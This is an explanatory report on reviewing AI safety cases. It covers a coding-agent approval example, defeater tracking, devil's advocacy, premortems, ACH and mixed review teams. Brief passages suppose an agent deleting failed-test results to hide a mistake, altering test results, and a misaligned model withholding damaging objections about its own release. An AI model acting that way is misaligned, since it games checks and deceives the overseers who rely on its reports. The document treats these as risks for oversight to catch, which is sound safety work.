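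The developers can reply that the trial supports the approvers' catch rate, but the other two rates are guesses. If only one change in 10,000 has a serious fault, the chance drops to about 14%. The company can therefore see from the counter-case that it most needs to measure the fault rate, which is unknown and makes a large difference to the answer.

Barrett and colleagues compare the two sides to defence and prosecution lawyers, whose opposite biases largely correct each other. But a court also has a judge, and a company needs someone who wrote neither case to choose between them. Opposite biases also don't help when both sides lack the same fact. If nobody on either team knew about the emergency route, both teams would agree that every change passes an approver. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the risk that a team working entirely on its own may produce objections unrelated to the original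 argument.

### Rewrite the claim

The developers can't keep their original claim after these findings, but the company doesn't necessarily have to give up on the agent. Often the developers need a more precise claim and a safer design. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who claim that a system is reliable because it "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if the failures in between are ignored. The engineers therefore have to claim that the system met N demands in a row without failing, and that no other failures occurred.

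The coding agent's developers decide to sort its changes. About 100 a day affect payments, logins or customer data, and only these will go to approvers. With the same eight hours, the approvers then have 288 seconds for each change, or nearly five minutes. The developers also close the emergency route, stop the automatic acceptance after 24 hours, and cancel an approval if the agent edits the change. Their new argument has five parts:

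- The sorting program sends every change that affects payments, logins or customer data to an approver.
- Approvers have at least four minutes for each change, even on busy days.
- Approvers see the change itself and test results that the agent cannot alter.
- Approvers reject at least nine in ten serious faults.
- An engineer can reverse any other change within ten minutes.

This argument is longer and less reassuring than "a human approves every change", and most of it needs new evidence. To check how changes are sorted, the technical specialist randomly samples those that would skip approval and counts how many should have gone to a person. The operations specialist looks up which days are busiest and measures how long a practice reversal takes at night. The security specialist tries to find a way for the agent to alter the test results, and checks whether a misleading summary changes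 approvers' decisions when they can also see the code.

The human-factors specialist repeats her trial at the new pace. Ten planted errors would be too few, because approvers who normally catch seven out of ten could catch nine by luck. If they catch all of 29, she can be fairly confident that their true rate is above 90%, since approvers with a rate of 90% or lower would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If they miss one, she needs 45 out of 46 for the same confidence. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

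Small doubts about the parts add up. If the company is 95% sure of each part and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in a conclusion that depended on seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that developers can be this sure of judgements about the future, such as whether executives would take a profitable system offline. Independent lines of argument for the same claim might help, because the others can still support the claim if one fails.

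The five parts also don't guarantee the main claim, since approvers may still miss one serious fault in ten. If the counter-case's guesses for the 100 risky changes a day are right, the company would expect 6.5 serious faults in three months, and approvers would miss 0.65 of them. The chance of a long outage or exposed data would fall from 79% to about 6%, provided that the other 500 changes can't cause either. An honest main claim would therefore be that such an event is unlikely, with the figure included so that the manager can decide whether the agent is worth that risk.

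### Record what happened to each doubt

By the end of the review, someone should have written down an outcome for every doubt. In the procedure that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, investigators may refute a defeater by showing that it is wrong. If it is right, the developers must change the argument or the system, or somebody must explicitly accept it as a minor remaining risk. Until one of these happens, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main claim. The coding agent's record might look like this in late October:

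| Doubt | Reviewer | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers have 48 seconds for each change | Operations | They now see only risky changes and have 288 seconds for each | Fixed |
| Approvers miss too many planted errors | Human factors | The second trial ends on 30 October | Open |
| Approvers rely on the agent's summary | Security | They now see the code first, and a misleading summary did not change their decisions | Fixed |
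| The test tasks were too simple | Technical | The agent did equally well on 150 changes like its real ones | Refuted |
| The agent could do harm while running its own tests | Security | The company has cut the agent's access to a minimum | Accepted by the manager until 31 January |

Four of the five doubts have an answer, but the main claim is unsupported until the second trial ends, because the argument depends on how many faults the approvers catch. Some engineers measure confidence by counting how many of the known doubts, or defeaters, they have resolved, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds.

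Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater. It records who raised the doubt and what they know about the subject, how and when they found it, which part of the system it affects, why it matters, and how the team dealt with it. It also lists the remaining risk and the events that should make the team reconsider the doubt. They also advise keeping a record of rejected doubts. If the company later gives the agent work on a different product, the 150 test changes will no longer resemble its real tasks, and the technical specialist's doubt will apply again. A new reviewer can see this only if the old doubt and the reason for rejecting it are still on file.

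The card's 16 requirements come from a review of 46 papers and from the researchers' experience. The researchers tried the card on two example systems but have not yet tested it with users, so there is little evidence on whether filling it in improves judgement. If a company requires a full card for every small doubt, reviewers may stop reporting small doubts.

### What a small team can leave out

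Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had six people work about one day a week for three months, or four person-months. Many companies won't devote that much time to a single decision, but some of the work produces useful results sooner than the rest. When the six compared their first lists with their final results, they found that many of the eventual concerns had been evident from the first solo reading, at least when they pooled everyone's notes. The more experienced members had found more. The first lists also contained a few significant points that the later, structured work never took up.

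A small team should keep the solo reading and pool the results. It should also write down the decision and the claim, since this takes an hour and everything else depends on it. It can list the claims and side-claims in plain sentences instead of using CAE diagrams and special software. It can also skip calculating overall confidence. The reviewers who formally weighed DeepMind's evidence found the exercise valuable but its results not directly useful, and they recommend it only if there is time.

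The team can shorten STPA by applying the four prompts only to the one or two instructions that matter most, such as the approver's decision and the order to shut the agent down. A rough sketch of the system is enough if it shows the people and how much time they have. The counter-case can be a single page, and a four-column table can replace the cards.

A team of two or three will probably lack expertise in at least one area. It can borrow a specialist for an afternoon to read the claim and write down doubts, a much smaller commitment than joining a review board. Barrett and colleagues also suggest using language models to search for defeaters, and Mylius thinks STPA suits this use because it breaks the analysis into small, defined tasks. A team can use a model to identify time pressure on approvers as a possible problem, but someone still has to find out how many changes arrive each day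 and how much time the approvers have.

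## Do devil's advocates and premortems improve judgement?

In the coding-agent example, the team that wrote the counter-case was assigned to argue that the agent was unsafe, though its members may have privately thought it was fine. Researchers have tested whether assigned opposition helps people decide, and whether it works as well as sincere disagreement. They have also tested premortems and a scoring method from intelligence analysis. Whether these methods help depends on what one wants to improve.

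### Opponents by assignment

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever their own view. In dialectical inquiry, the opponents also develop a rival proposal based on opposite assumptions. For example, if the developers of a coding agent assume that approvers read every change, the opponents assume that approvers read none and work out what the company should do in that case.

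In 1986, the management researchers David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared two forms of structured argument with consensus. Small groups of MBA students had to recommend a strategy for a company. In some groups, half the members made a proposal and the other half either criticised it (devil's advocacy) or argued for a rival one (dialectical inquiry). The consensus groups talked until everyone could accept a recommendation. Judges gave higher ratings to the recommendations and assumptions of the groups that had argued, and rated the assumptions from dialectical inquiry highest. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again, which matters for a company whose reviewers and developers must keep working together.

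Talking until everyone agreed seems to have added little. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either form of opposition produced better work than their members did on average as individuals, while consensus groups did not. The advantage of opposition was not limited to students. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found it again among middle managers who were rising quickly in their companies.

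The evidence is less clear on which form of opposition is better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a business game. Dialectical inquiry put them in a better long-term position than the other two methods, and they also liked it best, contrary to earlier findings. But Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found in 25 groups that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions, though it took longer (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). A company choosing between the two can reasonably take the one that is easier to organise, usually devil's advocacy, because nobody has to develop a second plan.

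According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Much of this research compared devil's advocacy with a weak alternative. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe the usual comparison as an "expert-based" approach without conflict, in which people receive advice that nobody criticises. A chief executive who reads only the developers' risk report is in much the same position, so the finding is a reason to provide a written critique alongside the report. The finding does not show that an assigned critic is as good as a colleague who really disagrees.

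### Dissenters who mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested that question in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The researchers had written all the messages that each participant seemed to receive from the other three. The participants all favoured a low sum, under $150,000. In two versions, one apparent group member argued for a high sum, either because she believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and her arguments were identical in both.

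Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons why they had been right, even though the role is meant to make people question their views.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps if everyone knows what the devil's advocate really thinks. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same prepared objections in each version. When the experimenter had assigned her the role of devil's advocate, some participants knew that she agreed with the objections, some knew that she disagreed, and some didn't know her view, but this made no significant difference. Participants produced more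 solutions, and more creative ones, only when she was a sincere dissenter whom nobody had asked to argue.

Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone who is playing devil's advocate. They can't change the advocate's mind, since she will keep arguing regardless, and she risks nothing by disagreeing. A person who holds an unpopular view and keeps defending it makes others consider that they may be wrong. This explanation is plausible, but Nemeth proposed it after seeing the results, and the experiments don't distinguish between these reasons.

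These results seem to contradict the research on business strategy, but the experiments tested different things. Nemeth's dissenters and devil's advocates used the same script, so only the listeners' reaction could differ. In the 1986 study, the critics had to find their own objections and the rest of the group had to address them. An assigned critic may therefore be useful for finding faults that nobody had noticed, which is valuable in a safety review even if she does little to open her colleagues' minds. Nemeth and colleagues also measured the number and creativity of ideas, not whether people reached the right decision.

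A larger experiment with working adults supports Nemeth on the value of real disagreement. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option from the start, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers tested whether the groups mainly sought information that supported the option they preferred, a form of confirmation bias. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did, partly because of its effect on the groups' confidence.

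Disagreement may help a group even when every member starts out wrong. Stasser and Titus found no such benefit, but a later hidden-profile experiment with 135 groups of three showed one. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate almost never found the best one. Groups that disagreed found him more often, even if no member had favoured him at first, and more often still if one had.

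Before assigning a devil's advocate, a company can find out who already has doubts. The OpenAI testers who had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, were sincere dissenters. When nobody disagrees, a long written critique may be the best substitute. In an interview for Schlitz's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose staff, after deciding on a purchase, spend several days writing a memo on why it is a mistake and then answer questions about it. She considers this about as close to real dissent as a company can get without a dissenter, but she cites no trial to support that view.

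### What the 30% figure measured

A premortem avoids making one person the opponent, because everyone imagines the failure. In the version described in Klein's (2007) *Performing a Project Premortem*, the leader tells the team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each member spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of, especially those that would normally seem impolite to mention. Members then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons have been listed. The project manager later uses the list to improve the plan.

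Klein supports the premortem with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events, and found that those who took the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than those who thought it merely possible. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, they did not assess how good the reasons were. The study therefore doesn't support Klein's claim, because the extra reasons could be trivial or wrong.

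A later version of the claim has even less support. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, tells its members in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* that studies have shown an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. But Mitchell and her colleagues were not studying project risks. They also attributed the extra reasons to certainty about the outcome, not to looking back on it, so a team told that its project will definitely fail next year might do as well as one that pretends it has already failed.

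### Premortems and confidence

The best-established effect of a premortem is to make people less confident in their plan. Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins published the main early test in 2010, which Collins describes. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some students did a premortem, while others used one of several other methods, such as listing pros and cons or only cons. Confidence fell about twice as much after the premortem as after either kind of list. When the students then thought of ways to improve the plan, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

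In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in confidence in an experiment with 53 students, who considered a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a possible security breach. Imagining that the plan had succeeded did not lower confidence. In a second experiment, with 43 students, premortems lowered confidence about equally whether people did them alone or in groups. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two, but a safety team that can't find a time to meet could reasonably collect written premortems from its members.

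Lowering someone's confidence improves their judgement only if they were too confident. If a safeguard has a 90% chance of working, a reviewer who lowers her estimate from 90% to 70% has become less accurate. The students were judging imaginary plans, so nobody could say how confident they should have been. The rise in their confidence after they suggested improvements is just as hard to interpret, because they may have fixed real weaknesses or merely felt better about the plan.

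Premortems may also lead people to blame a possible failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports this effect in four studies with a total of 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem lowered people's confidence, but those who did one were no more likely than others to do anything to improve their results. The studies concerned personal outcomes, and an engineering team might behave differently. Still, a team that imagines a disaster at an AI company could list outside causes, such as skilled attackers and hostile governments, and omit its own mistakes, such as a skipped check. The leader can guard against this by asking for at least one cause that someone in the room could have prevented.

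### Do premortems find real risks?

Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports the most relevant test, which compared premortems with brainstorming. Collins describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, who worked in teams of four to six. Each team learned one technique, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse that would set it off near a target instead of on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which technique each team had used.

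The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both plausible and creative, and they suggested better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious problems its managers had not foreseen, and the premortem teams were also more likely to name these problems. This result comes closer than the other experiments to showing that a premortem helps people find real dangers.

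Even so, 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten per technique. Brainstorming is also a weak comparison, because a few talkative members can dominate it. If the premortem teams wrote alone before speaking, as Klein recommends, the silent writing may have helped more than imagining failure did. Two other experiments more closely compared doing a premortem with describing the worst case. In one, with 72 participants, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. In the other, with 82 participants and an unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons.

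*Premortem light* reports a test in which teams of army cadets made plans and carried them out in a series of field challenges. They used a short premortem for half the challenges and their usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, they made better plans and fewer mistakes, got stuck on one idea less often, and took no longer overall. Nobody could repeat the experiment directly with risk reports about catastrophes, because a risk report, unlike a field challenge, doesn't soon show whether a plan works.

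EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of ordinary work at Savannah River, a US nuclear site. They produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each in about three hours. Projects at the site later listed 425 risks in their official registers, and 74% of these had come from premortems. EFCOG concludes that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques do.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The premortem always came first, so it was credited with every obvious risk, and later reviews could add only what was left. No project at the site used another method first. The remaining 26% may be the more useful figure for a safety team. Later reviews, which went through each project activity by activity, found 112 risks that the premortem had missed, and about the same proportion of these were serious as of those the premortem found. A team that stops after a good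 premortem will probably miss some serious risks.

### Scoring the evidence

Intelligence agencies teach their staff a more elaborate method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the US Central Intelligence Agency to counter confirmation bias. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations of what has happened, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

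Suppose an AI agent has deleted some test results, and investigators want to know why:

| Evidence | It misread the request | It was hiding a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous | Consistent | Consistent |
| It deleted only results of failed tests | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| It wrote that it was tidying up | Consistent | Consistent |

This scoring favours the explanation that the agent was hiding a mistake. It gives no weight to the ambiguous request because that fits both explanations, even though an agent is much more likely to misread an ambiguous request than a clear one. Bloomfield and Rushby's comparison of probabilities would account for that difference, which simple marks leave out.

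Trials with working analysts have been discouraging. In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published an experiment in which 50 intelligence analysts tested hypotheses with or without Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The researchers designed the problem so that they could calculate the correct probabilities. Analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

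Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami had reached a similar result in 2018. Analysts who had just learned ACH were better at recognising which information was useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate than those of colleagues without the training. The researchers did improve accuracy by correcting inconsistent probabilities and then averaging the estimates of several analysts, which together cut the average error by 61%. Probabilities are inconsistent if, for example, an analyst gives three explanations 50%, 40% and 30% when only one can be true, because the figures add up to 120%. An AI company could do the same with its reviewers' estimates of a risk with little extra effort, although averaging won't remove an error that all the reviewers share.

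The 2018 and 2019 papers come from overlapping teams, so they are not entirely independent. But other researchers have also found little benefit. In a 2019 experiment, Martha Whitesmith found that ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced the bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis.

### A language model as the dissenter

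A company that can't spare a person to play devil's advocate could use a chatbot. In a randomised experiment published in 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI system's recommendation to help with a decision, and had a language model argue against the recommendation in some groups and against the majority's opinion in others. They found some evidence that objections to the recommendation helped groups decide when to trust it. The groups did not find the discussion much more work.

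That result is promising, but it comes from one experiment with older models and a simpler decision than whether to release an AI system. Nemeth's findings also suggest that people may respond to the chatbot by defending their own view, because they know somebody told it to object. Its objections could still be useful if they contain something new, and it can read a long risk report much faster than a person. The company should not depend on the model under review to criticise the case for its own release, since a misaligned model might leave out the most damaging objection.

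### Students, managers and analysts

Sorted by what they measured, the results look like this:

| Outcome | Improvement | No improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | Treating an event as certain; sincere dissent | Devil's advocacy |
| Quality, as judges rated it | Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, compared with consensus; premortems, compared with brainstorming | – |
| Confidence | Premortems lower it, which may or may not be an improvement | – |
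| Mistakes in carrying out a plan | Premortems, among cadets | – |
| Accuracy of estimates | Correcting and averaging analysts' figures | ACH |

The evidence that these methods help people find risks is stronger than the evidence that they help people estimate them. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the only one of these methods that researchers have tested against a known right answer, and it did not help. Devil's advocacy and premortems might do better on such a test, but the ratings judges gave them can't show whether they would.

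Managers, engineers and analysts took part in several of the experiments, and devil's advocacy beat consensus among managers as well as MBA students. But Lehner's results suggest that a method can help beginners by teaching them a habit that experts already have. If so, experiments with students exaggerate how much a technique would help an experienced safety reviewer.

Experiments on students may also make premortems look less useful than they are. A student who has just read about a flu plan has no private worries about it, while an engineer may have known of a weakness for months. Klein describes a military software project in which a team member who had said nothing during a long opening meeting said in the premortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention.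 An experiment with strangers and an imaginary plan could not have brought out this kind of knowledge, but Klein invented the method and chose the example, so it doesn't show how often premortems do so.

In these short experiments, nobody could lose a bonus or annoy a manager by objecting, and most participants used a technique only once. If an AI company holds a premortem for every risk report, people may start copying their answers from the last one.

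A company could test premortems on its own reviewers at modest cost. It would give them an old safety argument whose faults were found later, choosing reviewers who don't know what went wrong. Half would do a premortem, and the rest would spend the same time reading and taking notes. The company would then count how many of the known faults each group found. It would learn more about its own reviewers this way than from another experiment with students.

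## Do mixed teams find more risks than teams of one discipline?

If four technical reviewers add a human-factors specialist and then find more risks, the reason may be her expertise or just the extra reviewer. Only a comparison of mixed and single-discipline teams of the same size can separate the two explanations.

### What each extra reviewer adds

Suppose each of *n* reviewers has a probability *p* of finding a fault, independently of the others. They all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted this formula to data from eleven studies of usability problems, which are features of a design that confuse people or slow them down. In some studies, researchers watched people use a program, and in others, evaluators inspected the design themselves.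 The average value of *p* was 0.31.

If *p*, the chance that a reviewer finds a given fault, is 0.31, each reviewer has a 69% chance of missing it. The chance that five reviewers all miss it is 0.69⁵, or about 16%, so together they should find about 84% of the faults. The first reviewer finds 31%, the second adds another 21 percentage points, and the fifth adds only seven.

*p* varied widely around its average. It was 0.12 in a test of a large office program, but 0.58 when specialists in telephone systems evaluated a telephone bank. Nielsen and Landauer expected *p* to depend on the evaluators' skill, the method and how polished the design already was. A company therefore can't assume that five people will find 84% of the faults in a safety argument.

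The formula also assumes that reviewers' findings are independent of one another. Nielsen and Landauer thought this reasonable for evaluators who inspect a design without talking to one another. But reviewers who never talk can still miss the same faults if their training makes those faults hard to see.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose a safety argument for an AI agent has 100 faults, 50 about the software and 50 about how staff will behave. A technical reviewer finds each software fault with probability 0.6 and each staff fault with probability 0.02. For a human-factors reviewer, the probabilities are reversed. In this invented example, each reviewer's average probability of finding a fault is 0.31, so the simple formula would still predict that five reviewers find 84 faults.

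Working out what a team finds requires a separate calculation for each of the two kinds of fault. The probability that five technical reviewers all miss a staff fault is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. Replacing one of them with a human-factors reviewer lowers it to 0.98⁴ × 0.4, or about 0.37.

| Team | Software faults it finds | Staff faults it finds | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five technical | 50 × (1 − 0.4⁵) = 49.5 | 50 × (1 − 0.98⁵) = 4.8 | 54 |
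| Four technical, one human-factors | 50 × (1 − 0.4⁴ × 0.98) = 48.7 | 50 × (1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.4) = 31.6 | 80 |
| Three technical, two human-factors | 50 × (1 − 0.4³ × 0.98²) = 46.9 | 50 × (1 − 0.98³ × 0.4²) = 42.5 | 89 |
| One of each | 50 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.98) = 30.4 | 50 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.4) = 30.4 | 61 |

Two reviewers from different disciplines find more faults than five from the same one. A company that hired only technical reviewers would need 46 of them to find 80 faults, because they find almost all the software faults early and then find staff faults very slowly.

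Replacing the fifth technical reviewer with a human-factors reviewer loses few faults, because the fifth technical reviewer adds fewer than two to those the other four find. The human-factors reviewer adds about 28. Even a weak human-factors reviewer, who finds only a tenth of the staff faults and almost none of the software faults, would add more than the fifth technical reviewer does.

The five technical reviewers would also struggle to tell how much they had missed. Nielsen and Landauer suggest a way to estimate the total number of problems from the first few lists. They divide the number of problems two people find together by the number one person finds, and subtract that ratio from 2 to get *p*. The estimated total is the number one person finds divided by *p*. In the example, one technical reviewer finds 31 faults and two together find 44, so *p* is about 0.58 and the estimated total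 is about 53. After finding 54 faults, the team would conclude that none were left, although 46 remained.

All this rests on the assumption that the two disciplines have nearly opposite strengths. If technical and human-factors reviewers both found every fault with probability 0.31, the five reviewers would find 84 faults whatever the mix. How much a company gains from a mixed team therefore depends on how much the specialists' blind spots differ.

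### Programs that failed together

Software engineers encountered shared blind spots in N-version programming, a method for making programs more reliable. Separate teams write *N* programs to the same specification, and the computer runs them all and uses the majority's answer. This works well only if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when separately written programs fail independently. For each input, they considered the share θ of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², whereas if failures were independent, it would be the square of the average of θ. The difference is the variance of θ, which is never negative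 and is zero only when every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, the programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The result follows because an input that makes one program fail is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods. An input that is hard for one team may be easy for the other, so in theory their programs could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. The technical and human-factors reviewers illustrate both results. On average, each misses a fault with probability 0.69.

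| Pair of reviewers | Chance that both miss a fault |
|---|---|
| Two technical | (0.4² + 0.98²) ÷ 2 = 56% |
| Two whose findings are independent | 0.69² = 48% |
| One technical, one human-factors | 0.4 × 0.98 = 39% |

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the theory to people who look for faults. They proved that using one fault-finding procedure twice never does better than it would if the two uses missed faults independently, but that two different procedures can do better if the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. They thought this was easier to achieve in fault-finding than in writing programs. A tester who runs a program and an analyst who reads its code are doing very different things, while two programmers are solving the same problem.

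Nancy Leveson, who later co-wrote the STPA handbook, and John Knight ran the best-known experiment on independence. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. They then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random test cases. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the results.

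Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded in more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 126 such tests would be expected. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the faults behind these failures were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

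Differences in background did not stop the programmers from making the same mistakes. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson identified in their first analysis involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, made several of the same mistakes as the others. Similarly, in an AI safety review, a machine-learning researcher from another organisation may be independent of the developers but still miss the same risks, because she learned the subject from the same papers.

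Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralise from their result, since they had studied only one problem and programs of no more than about 1,000 lines. They added that several versions may still be more reliable than one, though the gain would be smaller than if the versions failed independently. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that extra versions bring some gain in reliability, but no agreement on how much.

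Small differences between teams may not give them different blind spots. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the software development environment would do little to prevent the faults that make programs fail together. For a safety review, this suggests that choosing technical reviewers from different departments is a weak substitute for bringing in another discipline, although these experiments did not test reviewers.

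The question has become practical again because language models write programs cheaply. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. A company could just as easily ask one model to criticise a safety argument twenty times. If some faults are harder for that model to notice than others, Littlewood and colleagues' result implies that the twenty attempts will find fewer faults than twenty independent reviewers of the same average ability.

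### Two kinds of expertise

Usability research provides real figures to compare with the invented ones. In 1992, Jakob Nielsen asked three groups to look for problems in a printed exchange between a customer and a telephone bank. The customer tries to move $1,000 between her accounts, has to enter the amount in cents, and learns only at the end that she isn't allowed to make transfers. The groups were 31 computer science students, 19 usability specialists, and 14 "double specialists" who knew about both usability and telephone systems.

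Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, counted how many of 16 problems each person found. He then simulated groups by pooling the lists of randomly chosen people who had worked alone. The third column of the table below shows the result of applying the simple formula to each group's average.

| Group | Average for one person | What the formula predicts | What the pooled lists contained |
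|---|---|---|---|
| Five students | 22% | 71% | 51% |
| Five usability specialists | 41% | 93% | 87% |
| Three double specialists | 60% | 94% | 90% |

The formula overestimated how many problems every group would find, and the error was much larger for the students. More than half of the students found each of the three worst problems, but most of the other problems were found by hardly any of them. None of the 31 noticed that the system sometimes told customers to "press" a key and sometimes to "enter" it. Five students working separately would therefore mostly find the same few problems.

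The students' results would also have given too low an estimate of the total number of problems. When Nielsen and Landauer later fitted their model to these results, it implied a total of 12 problems, whereas the results of the other two groups implied 16. The five technical reviewers in the invented example made a larger error of the same kind.

Most of the double specialists' advantage came from a few problems specific to telephones. For example, the menu gave the number to press before saying what it was for, so a caller had to remember each number without knowing whether she would need it. Of the double specialists, 71% noticed this problem, compared with 11% of the other usability specialists, who were used to screens, where the order matters less. The two groups did about equally well on many of the other problems. Nielsen concluded that the double specialists had experience with this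 type of system but were not better at usability in general.

That supports the idea that a different kind of knowledge uncovers different faults, but Nielsen never put different kinds of evaluator in one group. His results can be used to estimate what would have happened, by applying the formula to each of the 16 problems separately:

| Group of five | Estimated share of problems |
|---|---|
| Five usability specialists | 84% |
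| Four usability specialists and a student | 81% |
| Four usability specialists and a double specialist | 90% |

The first figure is slightly below the 87% that Nielsen got by pooling real lists, because the calculation treats people of one type as interchangeable. Replacing a specialist with a student makes the group more mixed but worse, because the students were no better than the specialists at finding any of the 16 problems. A newcomer from another field helps only if she can find something that her colleagues tend to miss.

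However, all 16 problems in that comparison were usability problems, so if a computer science student had noticed that the bank's system was insecure, it would not have counted. Any experiment that scores a mixed team against one discipline's list of faults will underestimate what the other disciplines contribute. An AI company could make the same mistake if it let only its machine-learning researchers decide which of a mixed team's findings are important.

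A count of problems also doesn't show how serious they are. Across six designs, Nielsen found that evaluators were more likely to notice a given major problem than a given minor one, but minor problems still made up about two-thirds of the findings because there were so many more of them. Littlewood and colleagues similarly point out that a procedure can find many software faults that almost never cause a failure.

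Nielsen also found that evaluators working from a paper design had particular trouble noticing that something was missing. His explanation is that a person using a real system gets stuck when she needs a missing feature, whereas a reader just turns to the next page. Reviewers from several disciplines might share this weakness, because safety reviewers mostly read documents. To find a missing warning or undo button, a company may do better to have one reviewer use the approval tool than to add another reader.

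### Assigning different viewpoints

A company without a specialist could ask one of its technical reviewers to read as a specialist would. Software engineers have tested a version of this idea, called perspective-based reading, on documents that describe what a program should do. One reader reviews the document as a future user of the program, another as its designer, and a third as its tester. Each also does a task suited to that role. The tester, for example, drafts tests from the document.

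In 1996, Victor Basili and colleagues published an experiment comparing perspective-based reading with the way professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center usually checked documents. Both methods used the same number of readers. Every statistically significant difference favored perspective-based reading, and the benefit was greater for documents about everyday systems than for NASA's own documents.

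This comparison controls for headcount, but the developers who used the new method had both a viewpoint and a detailed procedure. They may have found more faults because the procedure made them read actively. If so, three readers who all followed the tester's procedure might have done just as well.

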